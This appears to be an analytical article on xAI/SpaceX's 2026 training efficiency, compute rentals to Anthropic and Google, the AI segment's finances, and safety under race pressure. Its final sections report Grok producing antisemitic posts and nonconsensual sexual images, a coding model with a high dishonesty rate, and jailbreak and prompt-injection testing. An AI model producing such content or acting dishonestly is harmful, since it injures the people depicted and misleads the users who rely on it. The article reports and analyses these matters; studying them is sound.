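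Reinforcement learning can lower MFU much further. The model has to write its attempts at a task before it can learn from them. It writes one token at a time, and the chips must read the active parameters from memory again for each new token. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 does about one operation per byte read for each answer it is writing. It would have to write roughly 300 answers at once to keep its arithmetic units busy, and it often runs out of memory first. The answers also differ in length, so chips that finish early may wait for the longest one.

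The standard formula counts only the tokens the model learns from, so time spent writing answers adds nothing to the result. If a reinforcement learning run spends 70% of its time writing and reaches 40% MFU in the rest, its overall MFU is:

0.30 × 0.40 = 12%

The best defence of xAI's figure is that the company may have been devoting a large part of its chips to reinforcement learning. That would make a number near 11% much less shocking, and comparing it with the pre-training figures for PaLM and Llama 3 would be unfair. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in 2025 that xAI had an unusual method of reinforcement learning that might help it overtake its rivals. However, the rival researcher presumably knew that other companies do a lot of reinforcement learning too, and still thought 11% was terrible. Nicolls, who could see how xAI was using its chips, was embarrassed by the figure.

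Finally, training is what The Information calls "bursty". Chips are used heavily during an experiment, then less while researchers study the results and decide what to try next. Inference is steadier because a popular service always has requests to answer.

These pauses make the 11% harder to interpret. Strictly, MFU measures a run while it is in progress, so gaps between runs should not affect it. But The Information mentions the gaps in explaining why xAI used so little of its chips' computing power, which suggests that the 11% may be an average over the whole fleet, including idle chips. If xAI's runs reached 30% MFU and its chips were training 37% of the time, the average would be about 11%.

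If individual training runs were efficient and only the average was low, the problem was mostly scheduling, and Nicolls could have reduced it fairly quickly by sharing chips better between teams. If the runs themselves reached only 11%, they would need better networking and training software, which take longer. Mujtaba blames software that was not yet mature enough for so many chips, and SpaceX's later decision to rewrite its training software supports that view. Very likely, xAI had both scheduling problems and inefficient runs.

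According to Ypyl's summary, some xAI teams also reran tests they had already completed so they could report higher chip usage. This claim is second-hand and may be exaggerated, but it is plausible because a team that leaves its chips idle risks losing them to another team. Rerunning old tests keeps chips busy without improving any model, so a manager who relied on usage figures alone could have mistaken this for progress.

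### The trouble with Colossus 1

Colossus 1 had several of these problems. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three data centre campuses working as one cluster, but the connections were too slow, according to *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026). The other two sites were more than ten miles from Colossus 1, and ageing network equipment made the delays worse. Ludlow's Bloomberg article relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and SpaceX did not respond to his request for comment.

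Distance alone was probably not decisive. Light takes about 80 microseconds to travel ten miles through glass fibre, while one step in training a large model usually takes several seconds. If the sites exchanged their results once per step, the delay would hardly matter. It would matter a great deal if one copy of the model were split across sites, because the chips might have to wait for each other thousands of times per step, and ten thousand such waits add up to 0.8 seconds. Engineers therefore try to keep chips that share a copy close together, ideally in the same rack.

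The capacity of the connection matters even if the sites exchange data only once per step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each site would have to send about 200 gigabytes of changes, stored as 16-bit numbers. This would take two seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabytes per second, and 0.2 seconds over one with ten times the capacity. The old network equipment is therefore a more convincing explanation than the ten-mile distance. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues described Google as a master of training across several data centres, so the arrangement had already worked elsewhere.

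Ludlow reports that Colossus 1 also mixed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200), newer Blackwell chips and some older processors, whereas Colossus 2 and a third site, Colossus 3, were more uniformly Blackwell. Colossus 1 had this mix because xAI built it quickly, installing whatever Nvidia could supply at the time. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate from the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities that the site had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s.

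When all these chips share a run, the fast ones finish their part early and wait. Tom's Hardware, following Mirae Asset, treats this as the main reason for the 11%, but the arithmetic does not support that. A GB200 chip has a peak of about 2,500 trillion operations per second, some two and a half times that of an H100 or H200. Suppose every chip in Colossus 1 gets the same amount of work, and that the H100s and H200s run at 40% of their peak, or 396 trillion operations per second. The GB200s can then go no faster:

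Useful work: 220,000 × 396 trillion ≈ 8.7 × 10^19 operations per second

Peak: (200,000 × 989 trillion) + (20,000 × 2,500 trillion) ≈ 2.48 × 10^20 operations per second

MFU: 8.7 × 10^19 ÷ 2.48 × 10^20 ≈ 35%

Mixing the chips lowers MFU only from 40% to 35%, because so few of them were the fast ones. Older processors slower than an H100 would lower it more, but engineers could leave them out of the run or give them less work. Mixing would have been a much bigger problem in the planned three-site cluster, where many Blackwell chips would have had to wait for Hopper chips in Memphis.

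Colossus 1 worked reasonably well by itself. xAI used it to train Grok 4, which led the Intelligence Index in July 2025. That September, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called it the largest fully operational single cluster in the world, leaving aside Google's multi-site training. SpaceX failed to combine the data centre with the newer sites, and then decided that it was worth more rented to Anthropic. Some headlines went further than Bloomberg's reporting and overstated the problem. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* says that SpaceX could not make the data centre work for Grok, and Tom's Hardware says that the company could not use it to train Grok.

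### Musk's account of the move to Colossus 2

Musk gave a simpler explanation when Anthropic announced the deal in May. He wrote that he had been willing to lease Colossus 1 because his company "had already moved training to Colossus 2". The programmer Simon Willison reproduces the post in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026).

Other evidence supports him on the move, but not on how complete it was. *Hyper Scaling AI Large Language Models* (alby13, 2026) records that on 8 April, the day Business Insider reported the memo, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once. They were a new version of Imagine and six versions of Grok with between 1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison quoted on 20 May, says that Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2. But two days earlier, according to Basenor's *Grok Gets Major Upgrades*, Musk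 had described a new Grok release as only "partially trained on Colossus 2". Some of that model's training must have happened elsewhere, most likely at Colossus 1.

Musk's explanation is compatible with Ludlow's. If SpaceX could not properly connect its old site to its new ones, as Ludlow's sources said, it had a good reason to move its training to the new ones. According to Musk's post, it had done so by early May. Musk also had reason not to dwell on the difficulties a few weeks before selling shares.

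The timing also weakens the idea that Colossus 1 alone explains the 11% figure. If Colossus 2 was training seven models by early April, some of the chips behind the figure were probably there, in a newer building with a more uniform set of chips. Newer chips have their own problems, and *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) lists the GB200's unreliability among its main subjects. Leaving Colossus 1 would therefore have improved xAI's MFU, but it could not have solved the problem alone.

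### Whether xAI met its two-month aim

No later MFU figure for xAI is public, so it is unclear whether the company achieved the significant improvement Nicolls wanted by early June.

The best evidence of progress is SpaceX's new training software. On 28 May, Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026) reported Musk's announcement that SpaceX had almost finished the first version of its own training system. Engineers wrote it mostly in C, a programming language that gives them close control over the hardware, and designed it for a particular cluster of 220,000 GB300 chips. Most AI developers use more general tools built around Python, such as Google's JAX, which run on many kinds of machine but cannot take full advantage of one cluster's exact layout. SpaceX planned to train Grok 5 with the new system, then write a similar one for inference to speed up reinforcement learning.

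Musk said that the new system might be more than ten times as fast as JAX for large training runs. This is hard to reconcile with the 11%, because a tenfold gain would bring it to 110%, and no run can exceed 100% of its chips' peak. PulseAugur's *xAI's Grok framework replaces NVIDIA JAX GPUs for major customer*, an automated and rather garbled summary of a post by SemiAnalysis, puts MFU under the old JAX software below 10%. Even from 9%, a tenfold gain would mean 90%, about twice what Google reported for PaLM.

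Musk may have been comparing the new system with JAX on a larger run than any xAI had tried, where JAX might do worse than 10%. Or the new software might use less precise numbers, which makes the chips faster but also raises the peak in the formula. He may also have been too optimistic, as he often was about Grok. His claim was about the potential speed of an unfinished system, so it is weak evidence of how much of its chips' computing power xAI was using in June.

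NVIDIA reported a more ordinary rate of improvement, with software changes alone making pre-training 1.5 times as fast in six months on the same GB300 hardware. At that rate, xAI would have gone from 11% to about 16.5% by October. xAI could have improved faster, because a badly tuned system has more obvious faults to fix than software that already works well, like NVIDIA's. But two months was very short for a rewrite on this scale. The new system was still unfinished on 28 May, with little more than a week left, so any large gain by early June would have had to come from repairs to the old software, better scheduling or the move to Colossus 2.

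The releases of Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 between July and September suggest training was going more smoothly by the summer. They are weak evidence about MFU, though, because a company can also release models faster by using more chips or starting runs earlier.

Musk was still worried about waste in November. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that he warned engineers that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offence. By then, any chip they used badly was one SpaceX might have rented to a competitor.

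## Renting the data centres to rivals

SpaceX can use each of its GPUs to train the next version of Grok or run the current one for customers, or it can rent the GPU to another company. Training earns nothing while it is under way, and may earn nothing afterwards if the new model is no better than its rivals. Running Grok earns money only if enough people pay to use it. A tenant pays a fixed monthly fee however well it uses the GPU.

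A chip is worth more to some companies than to others. In spring 2026 xAI was getting little training out of its GPUs and Grok was losing users, while Anthropic wanted more computing power for Claude's subscribers. Anthropic could therefore pay more for the chips than xAI was likely to earn by running Grok on them, and still profit.

### The contracts

SpaceX signed its agreements with Anthropic in May 2026. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX made the capacity available, according to the prospectus passage that Willison quoted. The three-year total is nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic got part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which SpaceX had struggled to combine with its newer sites. Anthropic planned to use the chips mainly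 for inference, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. In the prospectus, SpaceX described the deal as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity" and said it expected to sign more like it.

Google signed its deal with SpaceX on 5 June, a week before SpaceX's shares were due to start trading. Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with ordinary processors, memory and other components. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) put the total at $30 billion. Google is a slightly surprising customer because it designs its own AI chips. According to The Next Web, it described the deal as "bridge capacity" for its business product, Gemini Enterprise. That phrase suggests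 that Google needed chips quickly and did not plan to rely on SpaceX for long.

A third, much smaller customer, Reflection, develops open-source AI. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) notes that Nvidia had invested $800 million in Reflection, which was now renting Nvidia chips that SpaceX had bought.

| Customer | What it rents | Monthly fee | Runs until | Either side can leave |
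|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May terms) | All of Colossus 1, part of Colossus 2 | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | On 90 days' notice |
| Google | About 110,000 GPUs | $920 million from October 2026 | June 2029 | On 90 days' notice from 2027 |
| Reflection | GB300s and other hardware in Colossus 2 | $150 million from July 2026 | End of 2029 | On 90 days' notice after three months |

Anthropic then ordered much more capacity. By November, it was due to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which SpaceX expected to do in December. This figure comes from a New York Times report of 23 November, summarised in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026). Some other summaries say Anthropic was already paying that much, but this does not fit an estimate in Faisal's article that it paid about $5 billion in the third quarter, or less than $1.7 billion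 a month.

Anthropic could spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing power over the life of the agreements, according to its share prospectus. Even at $3.1 billion a month, it would take more than three years to reach that total, and neither company has promised to continue for that long.

### How much of the money is certain

The cancellation terms make the totals in the headlines much less secure than they look. Google's contract is worth about $30.4 billion if it runs for all 33 months. But if Google gave notice at the start of January 2027, it would stop paying around the end of March, after six months at the full rate:

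6 × $920 million ≈ $5.5 billion

This is less than a fifth of the headline figure. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) made a similar argument in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* the day after the announcement, and added that SpaceX would have to spend cash on the equipment before Google's money arrived.

SpaceX's accounts also suggest that only a small part of the money was committed. The cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter carried $14.1 billion in contracted sales, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), while the headline totals for the three customers come to about $81 billion. SpaceX probably counted only the payments due before a customer could end its contract.

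In posts quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, Musk himself emphasised the short commitment, calling the Anthropic agreement a 180-day lease that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice afterwards. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back at some point". His explanation is plausible, because a company that still hopes to train a leading model has good reason not to give up its chips for three years. It was also convenient in June, when investors might otherwise have concluded that Anthropic wanted an easy way out.

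According to Faisal's article, the initial lock-in periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic then gave 90 days' notice, SpaceX would receive about $9.3 billion more in rent at the full rate, and would then have a very large number of chips with no tenant.

### Google's $920 million and $800 million

The New York Times reported that Google was paying about $800 million a month, not the $920 million in SpaceX's filing. The likeliest explanation is that SpaceX had delivered fewer chips than it promised. If it missed the deadline of 30 September, Google had a choice after a one-month grace period. It could end the agreement immediately or keep the GPUs it had received and pay proportionally less, according to the terms quoted by Virginia Business. The fee would fall to $800 million if SpaceX had delivered about 96,000 chips:

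110,000 × ($800 million ÷ $920 million) ≈ 96,000

The timing fits, since the grace period ended about three weeks before the Times report. But no published account confirms a shortfall, and "about $800 million" could also be a rough figure from someone without access to the contract. Five days after the Times report, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) still gave the fee as $920 million, but it cited the June filing, which shows what Google agreed to pay for full delivery and not what it paid in November.

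### What a rented GPU earns

Google's contract gives the clearest measure of revenue per GPU, because SpaceX disclosed both the fee and the number of chips:

$920 million ÷ 110,000 ≈ $8,360 a month

$8,360 ÷ 730 hours ≈ $11.50 an hour

If SpaceX delivered fewer chips and cut the fee in proportion, the rate per chip stayed the same. If Google had all 110,000 chips and paid only $800 million, the rate was about $10 an hour per chip.

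Anthropic's original fee was lower, at about $5,700 a month per GPU, or $7.80 an hour, when divided among the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1. The true rate was lower still, because the fee also covered part of Colossus 2. Most of the chips at Colossus 1 were older, so a lower price is not surprising.

These figures are revenue, not profit. Google's fee also covers the processors, memory and other equipment around each GPU, and SpaceX has to buy electricity. If a GPU and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw two kilowatts, and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 16 cents an hour. Depreciation, the loss of value as equipment ages, is a much larger expense. If a chip and its share of the building and network cost $80,000 and last five years, they lose about $1,330 in value each month, or $1.80 an hour.

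On these assumptions, SpaceX would keep more than $6,800 a month per chip before paying for staff, repairs and interest, which is an excellent return if the rent continues. But if Google left at the first opportunity, it would have paid only about $50,000 per chip at the full rate. SpaceX would then need another tenant, or a profitable use of its own for the chips, to recover the rest of its costs.

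Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* gives a more generous estimate, based on a cost figure that SpaceX had removed from its prospectus. It calculated that SpaceX would recover its costs in 2.2 months even if they were twice as high as disclosed. This is hard to believe if the costs include the chips. At Anthropic's original fee, 2.2 months of rent is $2.75 billion, or $12,500 for each GPU at Colossus 1, and an H100 cost roughly twice that when new. The deleted figure may have covered only the buildings, or only what SpaceX had to spend to prepare the site for Anthropic.

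Running Grok could in principle pay better than renting. SpaceX's AI unit charged $6 per million output tokens for its summer models. To match Google's rent, a GPU would have to produce about 1.4 billion paid tokens a month:

$8,360 ÷ $6 ≈ 1,390 million tokens, or about 530 per second

A modern chip that answers many users at once can probably exceed this, and customers also pay for the text they send in. But to do so, the chip has to run day and night on paid requests, and Grok had few business customers and many free users.

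Training also uses chips that SpaceX could rent out, and inefficient training ties them up for longer. At xAI's 11% MFU, the earlier example, a model with 100 billion active parameters, takes about 11 million more H100 hours to train than it would at 40%. At $7.80 an hour, SpaceX would forgo about $87 million in rent for those extra hours. Low MFU was embarrassing in April, but the chips would often have sat idle otherwise, so the wasted hours meant lost rent only once there were tenants.

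### The AI segment before and after

SpaceX's AI segment combines Grok, X, the rented capacity and, since August, Cursor. In 2025 it had revenue of $3.2 billion and spent $12.7 billion on data centres and other long-lasting assets, according to Tunguz, citing the prospectus. Its operating loss was $6.4 billion, about twice its revenue. The loss in 2024 was $1.6 billion, according to *SpaceX AI Unit Posts $6.4B Loss While Mirroring Meta’s Infrastructure Strategy*.

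SpaceX did not own xAI in 2025, but the comparison with 2026 is still fair because SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) recalculates the company's earlier accounts as if it had owned xAI and X throughout.

The segment lost $2.47 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when no large tenant was paying rent, according to Fortune (2026). That was worse than the average quarter of 2025. In the second quarter the loss fell to $1.26 billion. Revenue rose 247% from a year earlier to $2.56 billion, but $1.6 billion of it came from the new cloud agreements. Without them, revenue would have been about $960 million, up only 30% from a year earlier.

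The third quarter was the first in which Anthropic paid full rent. The segment's revenue rose to $7.56 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), and it overtook Starlink as SpaceX's largest business. It made an operating profit of $431 million, whereas six months earlier it was losing more than $800 million a month.

These accounts don't make clear whether Grok makes money. The third-quarter filing splits the segment's revenue into $538 million from advertising and $7.022 billion from "solutions and infrastructure", according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The second category combines Anthropic's rent with Grok subscriptions and Cursor's sales. If Anthropic paid about $5 billion and Reflection $450 million, about $1.6 billion remains for everything else. Grok's share was probably small,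 because that remainder also includes half a quarter of Cursor's sales and whatever reduced fee Google paid before October.

Grok very likely still loses a lot of money. If SpaceX kept half of its $5.45 billion in rent as profit, the rest of the segment must have lost about $2.3 billion in three months, because the segment as a whole earned only $431 million. A lower profit on the rentals would mean a smaller loss, but the rest of the segment would have broken even only if SpaceX kept less than a tenth of the rent, which is unlikely given the figures for Google's chips.

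SpaceX's whole AI segment brought in 52% of the company's $14.58 billion revenue. Rent from data centres made up less than half, since the solutions and infrastructure category that includes it was only 48%. Some reports overstate the rentals, including the summary of Faisal's article, which attributes more than half of SpaceX's revenue to renting to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's estimated share was a little over a third, which is still a lot to earn from one competitor.

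The segment's profit is also small compared with its capital spending, which was $16.4 billion in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025. Most of that spending had not yet reduced profit, because companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they use it. If the equipment lasts five years, the third quarter's purchases will add about $820 million to costs in each quarter of that period, nearly twice the segment's profit. Rent, or income from Grok and Cursor, must therefore keep growing quickly for the segment to stay profitable.

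Gerut cites analysts' forecasts that SpaceX's total capital spending would rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in 2028. The company had also announced plans for $74 billion of data centres in Arizona and Texas.

Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argued in an October interview summarised by EconoTimes that the AI investment boom can last only if businesses outside the technology industry eventually pay for AI. SpaceX's filing does not show how much of the segment's revenue came from such businesses, but the segment's known large tenants are all AI developers. If demand for AI disappointed, Anthropic, Google and Reflection might all want fewer chips at once, and SpaceX would have trouble finding replacements.

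### What Musk told his staff

The New York Times reported on 23 November, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Musk had told staff SpaceX was falling behind in AI and that renting out its computing power was more lucrative than using it for its own products. SpaceX did not comment.

*Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reproduces the main message Musk reportedly gave staff: "The only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks". He reportedly added that a company that could not pay for its GPUs would either go bankrupt or "become a computer rental company", and told staff to "move the needle on revenue".

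Ehsan concludes that renting is better by Musk's own measure until Grok catches up. The arithmetic is right, but Musk probably didn't want his engineers to draw that conclusion from his message. He mentioned becoming a rental company alongside bankruptcy, as something that happens to businesses whose products fail. He seems to have been demanding that Grok earn as much from each chip as Anthropic was willing to pay.

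In August he had made the same point more bluntly by briefly renaming an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). According to Faisal's article, Musk also warned staff that he would treat wasting powerful chips as a betrayal of the team, and asked engineers to justify their use of expensive GPUs.

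The claim in August that SpaceX could not compete was odd, because Grok 4.6 had come within two points of the lead on the Intelligence Index, closer than any Grok model since the April memo. But a high score had not brought in many paying customers. That may be why Musk told his staff to stop looking at benchmarks, though he may also have been goading them.

Revenue per GPU corrects a weakness of benchmarks, since a model can score well and still be too expensive or too little known to sell. It also makes waste visible, because a team's unneeded chips lower the figure. But training adds nothing to the figure until the model is on sale. A manager who maximised this month's figure would rent out every chip and never train another model, and within a year or so xAI would have no competitive Grok to sell. Old and new chips also count equally, although a new one may cost twice as much.

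SpaceX's average revenue per GPU across its whole fleet was far below Google's rent. Its data centres had 1.7 gigawatts of capacity running at the end of September, up from 1.4 in June. At two kilowatts per chip, that is an average of about 800,000 GPUs over the quarter. The segment's revenue, including advertising and Cursor, works out to around $3,000 per GPU per month. Newly installed chips and chips used for training lower the average, so the gap does not mean that Grok was wasting that much revenue. Still, it shows why an engineer who asked for another thousand GPUs might have had to explain how much revenue they would bring in.

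### The projects SpaceX cut

SpaceX closed several AI projects in the autumn. In September it shut down its companions project, which made AI characters for users to talk to. Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, calls it a "tutoring programme", but the word is "companions" in other summaries of the Times report, and "tutoring" is probably a mistranslation.

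Engineers also moved from Digital Optimus, a project to build an AI office worker, to Grok's core features. There is no report in these summaries that SpaceX ended the project.

The largest cut came in November, when Nicolls announced that he was disbanding the team behind Grok Imagine. The team had about 60 people, according to the Times, and only a skeleton crew stayed to maintain the product. The Information separately reported around 60 layoffs, citing people familiar with the situation. The announcement shows that seven months after his memo, Nicolls still had the authority to close a team he had kept separate in his April reorganisation.

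Imagine is hard to justify by Musk's measure. Generating a few seconds of video takes much more computing than answering a typical question, and many people make videos for fun and would not pay much for them. xAI could instead use those chips to run Grok for programmers, or rent them out. The companions project had a similar weakness, since it was aimed at consumers when most of the money in AI was coming from businesses.

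However, a product that earns little today can attract users who pay later. Imagine was also one of the things that distinguished Grok from Claude. By cutting it, SpaceX bet that it could do better in coding and office work, where its rivals were strongest. SpaceX had just spent $60 billion on Cursor in that area.

### Retreat from building models, or a way to pay for them

The pessimistic reading is that SpaceX is giving up on competing with Anthropic and Google and is renting them data centres instead. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that Musk was reluctant about the rental business at first but embraced it so fully that his company held talks with Microsoft over the summer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later said he would lease capacity from SpaceX. At a New York Times conference in November, according to Faisal, Musk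 predicted that Anthropic would probably ask for another 10 gigawatts, about 4.5 times SpaceX's total capacity a few weeks earlier.

Renting also strengthens Grok's competitors. Anthropic planned to use the chips mainly to serve its subscribers, not to train Claude, but every chip it rents for inference frees another of its chips for training, and the subscribers' fees pay for more chips. SpaceX could end up funding its own models through deals that help its rivals stay ahead.

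The other reading is that SpaceX is renting out chips to pay for its own models. Building a leading model takes years of heavy spending, and in the first quarter of 2026 the segment was losing money at a rate of almost $10 billion a year. Rental income stopped the losses within six months. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, has said that the contracts leave room for the company's own training. The prospectus made the same claim in May, citing Grok 5 as an example of a model that SpaceX was training while it rented out capacity.

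Johnsen has an obvious interest in saying so, but a rough calculation supports him. Anthropic rents 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1. If it pays the same rate per GPU as Google, the $1.85 billion increase in its monthly fee covers about 221,000 more. Google rents 110,000 and Reflection perhaps 18,000, which brings the total to around 570,000. Those would use just over 1.1 gigawatts at two kilowatts each. SpaceX had about 2.2 gigawatts running at the end of October and aimed for 2.5 to 3 by the end of the year. Even if this estimate is well off, SpaceX would probably keep several hundred thousand GPUs for itself, about as many as xAI had in total when Nicolls called it "clearly behind".

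The cuts fit this reading better than they fit a general retreat. SpaceX closed side projects, but a company leaving the business would not have moved engineers onto Grok's core features or bought Cursor two months after going public. Still, spare chips do not guarantee a good model. SpaceX's AI unit had lost many of its researchers and had released no new Grok model since September, and a shortage of computing power had never been its main problem.

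So far, the rentals look mostly like a way to pay for Grok, though it is tempting to keep expanding them. In April Musk had to decide how much money to risk on catching up. Now every large training run also means giving up rent from a competitor, and that rent gets harder to refuse the further Grok falls behind. His priorities should become clearer from early 2027, when SpaceX can take chips back from Anthropic and Google on 90 days' notice, as he said it might need to. He will have a reason to do so if Grok 5 turns out well.

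## Safety work while xAI tried to catch up

Published accounts of Nicolls's April memo mention no safety goal, but the full text is not public, so he may have set one that went unreported. Either way, telling a company to catch up revives an old worry that AI developers who are behind will skip safety work to save time.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. That team's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

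Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, their capabilities range evenly from 0 to a maximum of µ, and no team knows how capable any of them is. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, x, its chance of winning rises by about x ÷ µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds x to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens in one race out of n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

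(s × e) ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If the result is above 1, every team takes full precautions. With five teams, full enmity and µ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know more. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 2:

| Race | Teams know nothing about capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
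|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

It isn't surprising that extra teams and extra enmity make the race more dangerous. It is more surprising that knowledge does too.

The claim that trailing developers cut safety is clearest when each team knows only its own capability. Each team then chooses a safety level of s = c ÷ (e × (n − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. With five teams and full enmity, a team with a capability of 2 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses 0.1. But in the model, the weaker team's low safety level causes no harm because that team loses.

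AI companies are closer to the case in which everyone knows everyone's capability, because anyone can look up test scores. In that case, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e. The runner-up can win only if it is less cautious than the leader by more than the gap between them, so a leader that is far ahead can be careful and still win. A company that closes the gap makes the leader less safe. By this reasoning, xAI would have added most to the danger in August, by putting pressure on Anthropic when Grok came within two points of the top of the Intelligence Index.

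### Objections to the model

According to *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the model applies to any technology where the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and each team can speed up by relaxing its precautions. Neither condition fits xAI very well.

No company had yet won a final victory in 2026. The leading developers overtook one another every few weeks, and customers could switch between them. People who expect a far more powerful AI can fairly reply that the real race is still going on. But in that case the model doesn't account for the harm a losing company's products do during the race, which was most of the known harm from xAI.

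Skipping safety tests also probably would not have saved xAI much time, because it would not have fixed the company's wasted chips, weak training data or loss of researchers. In the model's terms, µ was high, meaning capability mattered much more than risk-taking. Teams have little reason to cut corners in that case.

The objection with the most practical importance is that customers and regulators can punish unsafe products. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that an AI has to be safe in some respects to be any use in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. This is easy to do. Suppose every team, winner or loser, pays a penalty of 0.1 × (1 − s). Cutting safety by x now costs a further 0.1x, and the balance becomes:

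(s × e) ÷ µ = (1 ÷ n) + 0.1

With five teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 40%. The penalty is at most a tenth of the value of winning, so even fairly weak regulation could matter a lot if it reaches companies before they cause a disaster.

### Safety at xAI before April

Two anonymous former employees described xAI's safety work to The Verge in February, two months before the memo. One said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." By his account, the company had let its safety team go, which was partly why Grok turned to sexual content. He also said its models got little review beyond basic filters for things like child sexual abuse material. The other said that engineers released their work immediately and that for a long time no human reviewed it.

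Both men also complained that xAI was always catching up. Haste could explain why xAI released work without review, but the second man gave a different reason for the lack of safety. He said Musk was actively trying to make the model "more unhinged" because, to Musk, safety meant censorship "in a sense". If that is right, Musk would have wanted the same chatbot even if xAI had been ahead.

The timing of Grok's scandals supports the second man's explanation. Nolan recounts that Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic posts on X in the summer of 2025, and that xAI had to change it. Grok 4 led the Intelligence Index that same summer. If xAI's lag were the only cause, Grok should have behaved worst when the company was furthest behind.

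The larger scandal began late in 2025, when users posted large numbers of sexual images of real people on X that Grok had made without their consent. Some of the images allegedly showed children. Governments around the world began to examine the chatbot, and after some delay xAI said it had changed Grok to block such images. Public pressure worked, as the objection to the racing model predicts, but only after people had been harmed.

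xAI's conduct over a coding model in 2025 fits the racing argument better. It had published a risk management framework that set a maximum dishonesty rate of 50%. A week later it announced Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate on a test called MASK was 71.9%, according to the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI argued that the model was less capable of doing harm than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The argument about capability has some force. But a coding agent acts on other people's files with little supervision, so its honesty matters at least as much as a chatbot's. Coding was also the market in which xAI most wanted to catch up, although that alone does not prove haste was the reason.

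At the end of the year, xAI (2025) published a new Frontier AI Framework to comply with a California transparency law that requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. The law puts some pressure on a company that would prefer to publish nothing, but lets it decide how cautious to be.

### Who was responsible for safety

Jimmy Ba led safety as well as research until he left in February. The Verge noted that the organisation chart Musk shared that week had no safety team. Business Insider described nine teams in Nicolls's April reorganisation, and none was named as a safety team either.

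xAI was still doing safety work that spring. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is normally part of post-training, which Aditya Gupta led from April, and a company can also spread safety testing across several teams. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, the day before Business Insider reported the memo. It describes tests with standard jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. xAI also ran AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions in a document or web page can take over an agent. Outside evaluators tested an early version of the model, concentrating on catastrophic risk.

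xAI reported that Grok 4.20 refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. This is hard to square with the claim of "zero safety whatsoever", which The Verge's second source made about both the chatbot and the image model. He had left before the February restructuring, so xAI may have improved, or he may have been exaggerating. It is also possible for a company to test carefully for help with weapons while doing very little about sexual images. xAI wrote the model card itself, so its results need outside confirmation.

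### What the prospectus told investors

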